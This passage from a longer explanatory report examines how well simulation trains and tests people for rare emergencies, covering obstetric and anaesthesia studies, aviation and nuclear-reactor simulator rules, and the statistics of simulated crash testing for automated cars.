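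Supporters also apply the attendance standard unevenly. Papageorgiou and colleagues say in their 2025 review that hospitals must train more than 90 per cent of staff at least annually. In their own hospital in Hannover, only 35.6 per cent of staff took part over two years, though 92 to 100 per cent of midwives and 50 to 60 per cent of obstetricians did. Anyone who discounts a disappointing result in Scotland because of low attendance should also count low attendance against the favourable result in Hannover.

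Wales could provide a much better test. Renwick and colleagues describe a national rollout that began in 2019, with a central team supporting the 12 obstetric units. Members of that team attended 93 per cent of courses in the first year, and every unit taught the core parts, including shoulder dystocia on a high-fidelity mannequin. Within 15 months, 94 per cent of midwives, 90 per cent of obstetricians and 86 per cent of anaesthetists had attended. If the problem in Scotland was that the training was poorly run, injuries and low Apgar scores should have fallen more in Wales than in similar places without the programme. The 2021 report gives no patient outcomes because the team expected them to take at least two years to change. There was also no comparison group.

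Even if the defence is correct, the Scottish result matters to a health service deciding whether to buy the course. Sending four people from each unit on a two-day course and leaving them to train everyone else did not produce a measurable benefit in Scotland. Wales spent £375,000 in the first financial year on equipment, events and a support team, and hospitals paid for staff time on top of that. This may be good value if the training prevents even one serious brain injury, but nobody has shown that it does.

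These studies make it fairly likely that frequent practice reduces nerve injuries from shoulder dystocia. Staff can learn on a mannequin how to avoid a specific physical error, and in Bristol they demonstrably used the alternative technique on patients. The evidence is much weaker for broad outcomes such as survival, which depend on many things besides the skills a course teaches.

### Rescues soon after a rehearsal

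Trainers sometimes point to individual patients instead. Lawson and colleagues describe a second-year resident in New Orleans who encountered shoulder dystocia for the first time, brought out the baby's rear arm and delivered the baby unharmed. The resident credited a simulation practised that morning.

The rehearsal may well have helped, since it would have been fresh in the resident's mind and the manoeuvre is difficult to improvise. But most babies with shoulder dystocia escape nerve injury anyway. In Bristol, 92.6 per cent did before training and 97.7 per cent soon after it began. Even if training caused the whole difference, an unharmed baby is only about 1.06 times as likely with a trained doctor as with an untrained one, so a single good outcome is almost no evidence that the rehearsal made the difference.

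The timing is also less remarkable than it seems. The hospital has 3,750 births a year. If 2 per cent involve shoulder dystocia, it has about 75 cases a year and roughly a 19 per cent chance of at least one on any given day. A hospital that rehearses dystocia regularly will sooner or later have a real case on the same day as a rehearsal. People are also more likely to write about a case that went well than about a resident who practised in the morning and still struggled with a real case that afternoon.

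A report of a patient surviving malignant hyperthermia shortly after the team had drilled for it would have the same weakness, since at least 90 per cent of patients who receive dantrolene now survive. The report could still be useful if it recorded which rehearsed steps the team used and how long each took. To estimate how much the drill improved the patient's chances, researchers would also need to know about teams that had rehearsed and lost a patient, and about teams that had never rehearsed.

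## How reliably a simulated emergency tests a clinician

Simulation tests of individual doctors often give unreliable scores, mainly because a doctor who manages one simulated emergency well may manage the next one badly.

### How 263 specialists performed

The best evidence on practising specialists comes from a 2017 study by Weinger and colleagues, the same one in which anaesthetists who called for help did better. They filmed 263 board-certified American anaesthetists taking simulation courses at eight centres to maintain their certification. In each 20-minute scenario, one anaesthetist was in charge while another waited out of sight. The second could be called in from minute 9 and otherwise entered at minute 12. The patient had one of four emergencies: a toxic reaction to local anaesthetic, malignant hyperthermia, hidden bleeding during keyhole surgery, or an abnormal heart rhythm followed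 by a heart attack.

Ten independent experts had agreed on 72 critical performance elements, between 16 and 20 for each scenario. Seven anaesthetists then marked the recordings without knowing which centre each recording came from. They noted which elements the participants completed and gave separate scores from 1 to 9 for clinical management and behaviour. They also judged whether the doctor in charge had performed at the level of a board-certified anaesthetist.

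In the 284 usable recordings, participants completed 81 per cent of the critical elements but missed at least four in 46 per cent of encounters. Some did not give dantrolene to a patient who obviously had malignant hyperthermia. Almost a fifth of those treating the abnormal heart rhythm did not give the electric shock it required. The doctor in charge fell below the expected standard in 30 per cent of encounters, and in 43 per cent of those involving local anaesthetic.

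Help from a second anaesthetist raised 34 per cent of unsatisfactory performances to satisfactory, and only one satisfactory performance became unsatisfactory after the second doctor arrived. The 30 per cent figure therefore overstates how often a well-staffed hospital would mishandle such a case, but about a fifth of encounters were still unsatisfactory with two specialists in the room. Many participants from private practice said they rarely have another anaesthetist to call.

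Earlier simulation experience did not predict better scores. This is weak evidence against simulation training, because the researchers asked only whether participants had any such experience, so one unrelated session years ago counted the same as regular practice in crises. The odds of a satisfactory verdict were 2.7 times as high for anaesthetists under 40 as for those over 50, perhaps because the younger group had trained more recently.

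The volunteers were younger than the average American anaesthetist and more likely to work in an academic hospital, so Weinger and colleagues suspect the profession as a whole would do worse. But they were working in an unfamiliar room with unfamiliar colleagues, and they may have tried less hard than they would in an examination or with a real patient.

### When raters disagree

At least two raters independently marked 39 randomly chosen encounters. They disagreed on the pass or fail verdict in 11 of them, or 28 per cent. Some of the agreement on the others was probably luck, since two raters who each pass most doctors will often pass the same ones. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

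$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Weinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.48, so the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Even the published kappa may be too high. If both raters passed 70 per cent of doctors, they would agree by chance 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the observed 72 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.33. The published kappa implies chance agreement of about 46 per cent, which is possible only if one set of verdicts was mostly passes and the other mostly fails.

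Raters agreed much more on what the doctor had done than on whether the performance was good enough. The reliability of the checklist scores ranged from 0.77 for the heart attack to 0.93 for malignant hyperthermia, where 1 means perfect consistency. Two raters could both see that a doctor gave dantrolene late and still disagree about whether the doctor had done well enough. The verdict also combined clinical management and behaviour, and nobody had specified how much each should count.

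A board can reduce such disagreement by defining the standard more precisely or averaging several raters' scores. These raters had already had two days of in-person training and then individual coaching, and they had to match a panel's scores on practice videos before they could start.

### Why one scenario is not enough

Most of the 263 anaesthetists took charge of only one scenario, but 18 agreed to take charge of two. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) compared each of these doctors' scores across the two scenarios. The correlation was 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for clinical management, where 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that one didn't help predict the other. When two raters marked the same performance, their scores had correlations of 0.69 and 0.57.

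Behaviour was no more consistent than clinical management, although Sinz and colleagues had expected it to be, since communication and teamwork matter in every crisis. A doctor who led one team well did not reliably lead the next one well, which also weakens the case for general crisis skills.

Adding scenarios makes a test more reliable because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel out. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between doctors. If one scenario has reliability $r_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score over $n$ comparable scenarios:

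$$r_n = \frac{n r_1}{1+(n-1)r_1}$$

If a single scenario has a reliability of 0.2, a test of 16 scenarios would have a reliability of (16 × 0.2)/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8. Sinz and colleagues treat 0.7 as the minimum for most assessments and 0.8 as desirable when much depends on the result.

Other estimates come from less experienced participants and shorter scenarios. *Reliability and Validity of a Simulation-based Acute Care Skills Assessment* (Boulet, Murray and colleagues, 2003) covers 24 medical students and 13 first-year residents, who each managed six five-minute emergencies. There were two sets of scenarios, with two emergencies in common. Sinz and colleagues also cite a study of junior anaesthesia trainees who completed seven 15-minute scenarios. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results using the Spearman-Brown formula.

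| Participants and test | Published result | Reliability of one scenario | Scenarios needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and first-year residents, set 1 (Boulet and colleagues) | 0.74 for six scenarios | 0.32 | 9 |
| Students and first-year residents, set 2 (Boulet and colleagues) | 0.53 for six scenarios | 0.16 | 22 |
| Junior anaesthesia trainees (cited by Sinz and colleagues) | 0.81 for seven scenarios | 0.38 | 7 |
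| Specialists, behaviour (Sinz and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.21 between two scenarios | 0.21 | 16 |
| Specialists, clinical management (Sinz and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.22 between two scenarios | 0.22 | 15 |

The figures for specialists are very uncertain. With 18 doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. Three scenarios would be enough for a fair test if the true correlation were 0.6, but no number would be enough if it were zero or below. Still, the larger studies of trainees also suggest that a fair test needs many more scenarios than one.

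Adding scenarios to a test improves its reliability more than adding raters does. When Boulet and colleagues recalculated their results with one rater instead of four, reliability fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 in one set and from 0.53 to 0.46 in the other. Their raters agreed almost perfectly on the scores, so the extra raters added little. Extra scenarios add more because a student who can treat a collapsed lung might still mismanage a heart attack.

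Sinz and colleagues estimate that specialists would need more than 20 scenarios to reach a reliability of even 0.7, which is more pessimistic than the figures in the table. Their calculation assumes that the same two raters mark every scenario, so if one of them tends to be harsh towards a particular doctor, that bias never averages out. For behaviour in one pair of scenarios, this bias would keep reliability below about 0.6 however many scenarios the doctor completed. A board could reduce the problem by assigning different raters to each scenario.

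Sixteen 20-minute scenarios would take more than five hours, not counting breaks or debriefing. More scenarios would fit in a day if they were shorter, but shorter scenarios leave out much of what makes a real crisis hard, such as uncertainty that develops slowly and colleagues who need persuading. Sinz and colleagues suspect that rigorously examining specialists with realistic crises would be impractical, though they hesitate to conclude this from so few participants.

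Weinger and colleagues state that performance in one scenario is not enough to judge an individual's competence. Their 30 per cent figure applies to the group they tested, not to any one anaesthetist in it.

### Setting a pass mark

A certifying board also has to set a pass mark. In the Angoff method, a common approach, experts imagine a barely competent doctor and estimate the chance that this doctor would complete each action. For the six actions on the earlier malignant hyperthermia checklist, they might estimate 0.95 for stopping the trigger, 0.95 for calling for help, 0.6 for hyperventilating, 0.9 for giving dantrolene, 0.8 for cooling and 0.8 for checking potassium. These add up to 5, so the pass mark would be five actions out of six.

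But a candidate could then omit dantrolene, do everything else and pass. The board could give dantrolene extra weight or make it compulsory. Boulet and colleagues weighted actions from 1 to 4 by their importance to the patient. The same problem arises when a board averages scores across scenarios, because treating asthma well can make up for a fatal error in treating malignant hyperthermia.

The borderline-group method sets the pass mark using performances that examiners have seen, instead of an imagined doctor. Examiners complete the checklist and separately label each candidate a clear pass, a clear fail or borderline. The average checklist score of the borderline candidates becomes the pass mark. The method depends on examiners agreeing about what "borderline" means.

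Boulet and Murray (2011) write in *Assessment in anesthesiology education* that boards have well-tested ways of setting standards for knowledge examinations, but researchers have done only some of the equivalent work for simulations. They add that a checklist can miss the order and timing of actions, which matter a great deal in an emergency.

Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Eight of Sinz and colleagues' anaesthetists did both scenarios, and their behaviour scores averaged 3.2 out of 9 in the local anaesthetic case and 5.9 in the hidden bleeding case. Each scenario needs its own pass mark, because with a single pass mark for all of them, a candidate's result would depend heavily on which case came up.

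Even a well-chosen pass mark leads to wrong decisions when scores are imprecise. In Boulet and colleagues' test, the standard error was 6.2 percentage points, which is the typical distance between a candidate's score and their true level. Residents in that study averaged 65 per cent and medical students 57. If the pass mark is 60 per cent and errors follow a normal curve, a candidate whose true level is 55 will pass about 21 per cent of the time, and one whose true level is 65 will fail just as often. Raising the pass mark to 65 would reduce the weaker candidate's chance of passing to about 5 per cent, but the stronger one would fail half the time.

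### Whether scores predict real performance

If simulator scores measure something useful, experienced doctors should usually score higher than beginners. *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees* compared residents at five Canadian universities and found that those in later years of training scored significantly higher in all three scenarios. But Murray, Boulet and colleagues, in *Performance of residents and anesthesiologists in a simulation-based skill assessment*, found that 35 experienced anaesthetists did about as well as residents well into their training, and only the newest residents scored lower. Years of routine work may add little to crisis skills, or the test may not measure what experienced doctors do better.

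The most direct evidence comes from *Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019). At Queen's University in Canada, examiners scored emergency medicine residents in up to four simulated resuscitations, and supervisors scored them in real ones on the same scale. For the 17 residents with enough data, the correlation between average simulation scores and average real-world scores was 0.63.

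This is encouraging, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.85. The residents ranged from first to fifth year, so both scores could have risen with seniority even if simulation could not distinguish between residents in the same year. Residents also helped choose which real cases supervisors scored, and may have chosen ones that went well. The largest group of real cases was cardiac arrests, which emergency doctors see fairly often, so the result provides little direct evidence about rare emergencies.

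*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* tested how doctors decide which injured patients to send to a trauma centre. Their ability to recognise severe injuries in the simulation matched their real performance only among those with high caseloads. The doctors' willingness to transfer simulated patients did not match what they did with real ones.

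Weinger and colleagues make the less direct argument that the errors they saw, such as delays in giving blood or in telling the surgeon about a problem, also appear in reports of real crises. This is good evidence that the scenarios reproduced real difficulties, but not that the doctors who made these errors in the simulator are the ones who make them with patients.

Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything. The score from a single scenario with a reliability of 0.2 can correlate with a doctor's real ability at no more than about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), however realistic the scenario is. A longer test would raise this maximum.

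The American Board of Anesthesiology (2026) reports that doctors with better certification examination results were less likely to face later action against their medical licences. These were written and oral examinations, not simulated crises, and doctors can lose their licences for reasons unrelated to how they handle emergencies.

### Where simulation counts towards certification

Anesthesiologists in the United States can become certified without managing a crisis on a mannequin. The practical part of their final examination has seven eight-minute stations. According to the American Board of Anesthesiology's *APPLIED Exam Manual* (2024), five test communication and professionalism, one tests reading monitors and heart scans, and one tests using ultrasound. Candidates also sit two 35-minute oral sessions in which the board says examiners assess judgement and adaptability to unexpected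 changes, so they may have to discuss a crisis.

Examiners mark most of the stations from recordings. Before each week of remote marking, they complete a 15-minute online module and review a manual, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology's *Examiner Handbook* (2026). That may be enough for short, focused encounters, but to mark a crisis with several plausible diagnoses, examiners would probably need preparation closer to what Weinger's raters received.

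The American Board of Anesthesiology made simulation optional for keeping a certificate from January 2016, according to a notice posted by the Texas Society of Anesthesiologists. Under the current rules in the board's *MOCA QI Activities*, anaesthetists need 25 points every five years from a list of improvement activities. A course at an endorsed simulation centre earns three points an hour, and doctors who complete its follow-up work can earn all 25. They can also earn the points without simulation, for example by leading a hospital improvement project. Doctors earn the course points by taking part, so one who handles the scenarios badly can still receive them.

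Other countries have used simulators more directly. *Challenges and Opportunities* (2018) reports simulator stations in Israel's national anaesthesia board examination, which residents take at the end of training, and in Britain's primary examination, which comes much earlier. McIndoe, in *High stakes simulation in anaesthesia*, traces the British station to 2004, when the Royal College of Anaesthetists decided to pilot a full-body simulator. Canada has a national simulation curriculum for assessing anaesthesia residents' competence, which Sinz and colleagues cite as an example of testing skills that traditional examinations do not cover.

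The American examination may move in the same direction. In 2027 every candidate will take an eighth station on either airway management or teamwork, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology (2026). The board will use the scores to evaluate the new stations, and the scores will not affect candidates' results.

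## Simulator tests required by law in aviation and nuclear power

Airline pilots and reactor operators, unlike American anaesthetists, must pass repeated simulator tests to keep their jobs. They practise handling emergencies such as an engine failure at take-off or a leak of reactor coolant, although most will never face a real one.

### Comparing a simulator with the aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first accepted simulators only as a supplement to training in the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), better simulators led the agency in 1980 to let airlines do up to 100 per cent of the required training, testing and checking in them, depending on the simulator's level. A pilot can therefore qualify on a type of airliner before flying it. The pilot then makes their first passenger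 flights in it beside a supervising pilot, much as a first-year resident works with a senior doctor in the room.

Full flight simulators, which reproduce the whole cockpit, come in four levels from A to D. Levels C and D must be able to move and rotate in every direction. To qualify a simulator under 14 CFR Part 60, the FAA regulation on these devices, its operator has to pass objective and subjective tests. In an objective test, engineers feed the simulator the control movements that a test pilot made in the real aircraft, then compare the two responses. For each measured quantity *y*, such as airspeed, the difference has to stay within a set tolerance ε:

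$$|y_{\text{simulator}}(t) - y_{\text{flight}}(t)| \le \varepsilon$$

The stall warning, for example, has to come on within 3 knots of the speed in the flight data. In the subjective tests, pilots fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the aircraft. Operators have to repeat the tests for as long as they use the simulator, since worn parts or new software can change how it responds.

This method works only where somebody has flown the aircraft and recorded what happened. Manufacturers have good data on engine failures at take-off, because test pilots stage them before an aircraft enters service. They have much less data on how an airliner behaves outside normal flight.

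### The recurrent check

Under 14 CFR 121.441, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check or complete a simulator course every six months, and must pass the check at least once every 12 months. Other pilots can go longer between checks, and some airlines follow an approved alternative programme with its own schedule. The standard check includes an engine failure during take-off, an abandoned take-off, and an approach and landing with an engine out. On the standard schedule, a captain would attend about 60 sessions over 30 years.

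That is far more practice in handling crises than most doctors get. But the required events change little from one session to the next, so an experienced captain knows fairly well what to expect.

### Colgan Air 3407

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The airflow separates from the upper surface and lift drops. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, which can feel wrong when the ground is close. On the Q400, a twin-propeller airliner, a "stick shaker" vibrates the control column as a warning. If the angle keeps increasing, a "stick pusher" moves the column forward.

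On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Q400, was approaching Buffalo, New York. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* describes how the crew lowered the landing gear, reduced thrust and let the speed fall until the stick shaker and stick pusher activated. The captain overrode them by pulling the column all the way back, which fully stalled the aircraft. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

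The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named stall training as one of the main safety issues in its investigation report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010). Its findings, which the FAA has reposted as *Colgan Findings* (2022), criticise airline training at the time. Pilots practised the approach to a stall, but this did not fully prepare the accident crew for an unexpected stall and did not cover how to recover from a fully developed one. Pilots in other accidents had also responded wrongly to the stick pusher.

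The NTSB recommended that airlines train pilots on fully developed, unexpected stalls and let them experience the stick pusher in a simulator. It also asked the FAA to set minimum fidelity standards for simulators used in this training. Training in an inaccurate simulator could do harm. If the simulated aircraft stays steady after the wing stalls but the real aircraft rolls sharply, pilots will practise recovering from a stall unlike the one they would face in flight.

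After Congress ordered new rules in 2010, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added stall and upset recovery to airline training. (An upset is an unintended steep pitch or bank, or an unsafe speed.) Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply and could start earlier, but the FAA warned, in a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that many full flight simulators lacked the data for full stalls and upset recovery. These simulators had passed every required test but were unsuitable for teaching the stall recovery that the Colgan crew had needed.

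The FAA proposed standards for simulating these manoeuvres in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014) and adopted them in 2016. For full stalls, the standards rely partly on the judgement of pilots who know how the aircraft stalls, because flight data are scarce and the airflow is unsteady. Pilots' judgement is weaker evidence than a match with recorded flights, but a model checked this way is still much better than an untested one.

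The resulting rule, 14 CFR 121.423 (eCFR, *Pilots*), requires airline pilots to practise the following every 24 months: slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from upsets, full stalls and, if the aircraft has one, stick pusher activation. They must use a simulator rated Level C or higher, although the FAA can allow another method for up to 12 months at a time if an airline cannot get enough simulator hours.

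The rule describes the full-stall exercise as "instructor-guided hands on experience". The NTSB had asked for unexpected stalls, but the rule allows stalls that the pilot expects. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) gives airlines non-binding advice on training and checking pilots for both impending and full stalls.

### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how much surprise affects pilots' responses to emergencies. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies that airlines regularly drill: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency both as it is usually presented in training and without warning.

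The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another in the familiar version, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They were qualified and had practised these events many times, so lack of practice is a poor explanation for the difference. Casner and colleagues argue that routine drills give pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when to use it.

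A check can measure the second step without the first:

$$P(\text{handled}) = P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{correct response} \mid \text{recognised})$$

Suppose a pilot recognises 80 per cent of unexpected stalls in time, and responds correctly to 98 per cent of those. The pilot will handle about 78 per cent of real stalls, but an examiner who announces the stall will see a success rate of 98 per cent. Testing with more announced stalls would make the examiner's estimate more precise but no closer to 78 per cent.

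The study was small, and it cannot show how large the gap is in real flights. Pilots in a simulator, like anaesthetists, know that something may go wrong, which makes them harder to surprise, so the real gap could be larger. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman and colleagues, 2017), a separate experiment with 20 airline pilots, also found that pilots followed the trained stall recovery less closely when the stall surprised them.

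Landman and colleagues (2018) then tried a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in an aircraft model unfamiliar to most of them. Ten had varied problems that came unpredictably, while the other ten practised in a predictable, unvarying way. All 20 then faced a surprise scenario that required them to apply what they had learned.

The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but they understood and handled the surprise scenario better. Judging the two methods by performance during training would therefore have favored the worse one. The two groups did about equally well on control tests that did not depend on the lesson, so the difference in the surprise scenario probably came from the practice. With ten pilots in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain, and the experiment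 does not show how long the advantage lasts.

### The reactor operator's test

The people at the controls of an American nuclear reactor need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), as it stood in July 2026, limits each licence to one facility and six years. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. Those who fail must wait two months to reapply after the first failure, six months after the second and two years after each later one.

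The operating test has two parts, a walk through the plant and a session that normally takes place in a simulator. eCFR's *Operating tests* lists 13 abilities, including controlling the reactor in an emergency, operating its cooling systems and working within the control-room team, and examiners test a sample of them. The company that operates the plant may write the test, but the NRC must approve it. Part of the content comes from Licensee Event Reports, which are plants' incident reports to the NRC, so the test can include faults that happened at other plants.

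One older NRC scenario, for a reactor that boils its cooling water, begins with a fairly ordinary problem. Turbine vibration increases, and the crew has to reduce power quickly. A small leak then opens inside the drywell, the enclosure around the reactor vessel. The main water supply pumps and a steam-driven backup fail. The remaining pumps work only at low pressure, so the crew must depressurise the reactor before refilling it. The scenario contains six malfunctions (the target is five to eight) and two critical tasks (the target is two or three).

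A critical task plays the same role as a critical performance element in medicine. In *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), the NRC revised how examiners choose these tasks and grade mistakes on them. The revised standards have applied to new licensing examinations since March 2022. Reviewers also grade the test itself, and in a worked example in the standards they reject 4 of 15 individual tasks and 3 of 33 scenario events, or 14.6 per cent of the items.

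The requalification rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires reactor operators to take an operating test every year and rehearse 27 listed operations and failures. They repeat 12 of these every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including a broken steam line and control rods that will not move. Six of the annual items and all 15 of the others are faults or emergencies, so an operator who follows the list rehearses such events 81 times over a six-year licence (6 × 6 + 15 × 3). The NRC can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

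NRC used to trust simulators less. According to NRC (2001), industry and public commenters had once pointed to uncertainties in the technology and the small number of simulators built for particular plants. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that the simulator on which the operators had trained could not reproduce the conditions they met that day. In 1987 NRC made a simulator session a standard part of the operating test, but applicants still had to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity in the real plant. Since 2001 they have been able to make those changes on a simulator instead.

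The simulator normally has to copy the control room and systems of a specific plant. Under eCFR's *Simulation facilities*, a simulator that applicants use for the five required changes must also model the fuel most recently loaded into the reactor. Whoever runs the simulator must test it throughout its life, correct any discrepancies, and show the NRC any test failures that remain when an examination is due.

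These tests compare the simulator with "actual or predicted" plant performance. For an ordinary shutdown, engineers can use the plant's own records. They can't safely break a large coolant pipe to collect data, so for the most severe accidents they have to compare the simulator with calculations. If the calculations are wrong, the simulator can pass its tests and still show trainees the wrong plant behavior.

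The list of 27 cannot include a failure that nobody has thought of. After Three Mile Island, plants partly dealt with this by rewriting their emergency procedures to respond to symptoms, so operators who see the water level falling can act to restore it before they know the cause. This helps with unforeseen faults as long as they produce familiar symptoms.

Some of these requirements may soon change. The changes that the NRC proposed in September 2026 included more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The expected date of the final rule is 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

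### Where medicine falls short

Regulators in both fields accept simulator results because they can check the simulator, specify most of the failures in advance, repeat the test and revise it after incidents. This doesn't prove that people who pass will do well in a real emergency, and serious accidents are too rare to compare many pilots' or operators' test results with how they later performed. The main argument for these tests is the engineering one that the simulator responds as the machine would.

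Medicine cannot make that case as strongly. Aircraft of the same type behave much alike, and a reactor simulator copies a single plant, but patients differ. Nobody can trigger malignant hyperthermia in volunteers to record how fast their carbon dioxide rises. Even so, manufacturers could check mannequins more thoroughly than they do. The mannequin that was far harder to ventilate through a face mask than real patients would have fallen outside any sensible tolerance.

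A list of emergencies would be easier to produce. Anaesthetists already have crisis manuals, and a board could require candidates to manage every event in one. The list would be incomplete, because doctors cannot work through the parts of a patient as engineers can with a machine they designed. But pilots and reactor operators don't have a complete list either.

The difference in repetition is largely a matter of policy and cost:

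| Who | Simulated exercise | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Airline captain | Proficiency check | Every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every six |
| Airline pilot | Full stall, stick pusher and upset recovery | Every 24 months |
| Reactor operator | Operating test | Every 12 months |
| Reactor operator | Loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater | Every 12 months |
| Reactor operator | Broken steam line, control rods that will not move | Every 24 months |
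| US anaesthesia resident | One simulated clinical experience, with no pass mark | Every 12 months |
| Certified US anaesthetist | None compulsory | Not applicable |

More frequent sessions alone would not make medical scores reliable, because a board that tested a specialist on one scenario a year would need about 15 years to collect enough scores to judge the specialist fairly.

Medicine also learns less systematically from its accidents. Britain's NAP7 audit ran for only a year, and registries of malignant hyperthermia miss many cases. Flight recorders helped the NTSB trace the Colgan crash to a particular gap in training. Operating theatres usually have no such recorders, so after a death a hospital may be unable to establish who noticed the patient's rising carbon dioxide, or when.

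## Simulated crashes as evidence about automated driving

Automated cars record what their cameras and other sensors detect, so engineers can replay a near miss in a simulator and change it, for example by making the other driver brake later. They can also test how newer software would have responded. Developers have been simulating rare failures in driving for longer than in any other use of AI. They rely on simulation partly because serious crashes are so rare that road testing takes too long to show that a car is safe.

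### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long it would take. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a car needs this many miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

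A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, and it could not have a single fatal crash in that time. Stronger claims need far more driving, while claims about common events need far less:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
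| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers', with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, including simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even with those methods.

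Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven about that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than people do, but it doesn't settle RAND's original question because Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together.

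The total also came too late to justify putting the cars on the road. Waymo decides whether each version of its software is ready before releasing it, using a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. It later uses the road record to check whether the decision was sound. A new version has no driverless miles of its own, so the evidence for releasing it must come from other sources.

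### Making rare crashes common

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a car's crash rate as the probability of a crash across all traffic scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs on real roads. The simplest way to estimate this rate is to simulate scenarios at their natural frequencies and count the crashes. But nearly all of these scenarios will be uneventful, so the simulator has to cover about as many miles as a real fleet would.

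Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If a scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on real roads and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{crashes}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a dangerous cut-in, in which another car swerves into the lane just ahead, happens once in a million kilometres of real driving. The simulator produces one every hundred kilometres, so 10,000 simulated kilometres contain about 100 cut-ins. The automated car crashes in five of them. Each crash has a weight of (1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/10,000, which gives

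$$\frac{5 \times 1/10{,}000}{10{,}000\ \text{km}} = 5 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{per km}$$

or 5 crashes per 100 million kilometres. At the natural frequency, 10,000 kilometres would have had about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one cut-in.

Multiplying the conditional failure rate (5 crashes in 100 cut-ins) by the frequency of cut-ins gives the same answer. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as the calculation for malignant hyperthermia, because it depends on a real frequency that the simulator cannot supply. If cut-ins happen once in 200,000 kilometres, the weight should be 1/2,000, and the same five crashes imply 25 per 100 million kilometres. Running the simulator for longer would narrow the statistical uncertainty, which is considerable with five crashes (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.6 to 12), but correcting this error requires recordings of real traffic. Ten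 million kilometres of recordings would contain only about ten cut-ins, so the true frequency could still be roughly half or twice the estimate.

Importance sampling can also miss a danger that the simulator's designers underrate. Suppose a motorcycle squeezes past the car once in a million kilometres of real driving, but the simulator includes this only once in ten million. A test of 10,000 kilometres then has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing the event, so almost every test will put the rate of these motorcycle crashes at zero. If a test does include one such crash, the crash has a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps to one per thousand kilometres. The method is correct on average over many tests, but any single test would mislead the developer.

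A real scenario is more complicated than a single cut-in because its probability depends on everything the surrounding drivers do from moment to moment. The weight is a product of many ratios, and errors in them multiply. If a model of human drivers overestimates the probability of each of 20 successive choices by 10 per cent, the weight is 6.7 times too large (1.1²⁰). *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) tests importance sampling with neural networks on such a case, in which one car moves in front of an automated car while another follows behind. The positions and speeds of the surrounding cars can vary at every time step.

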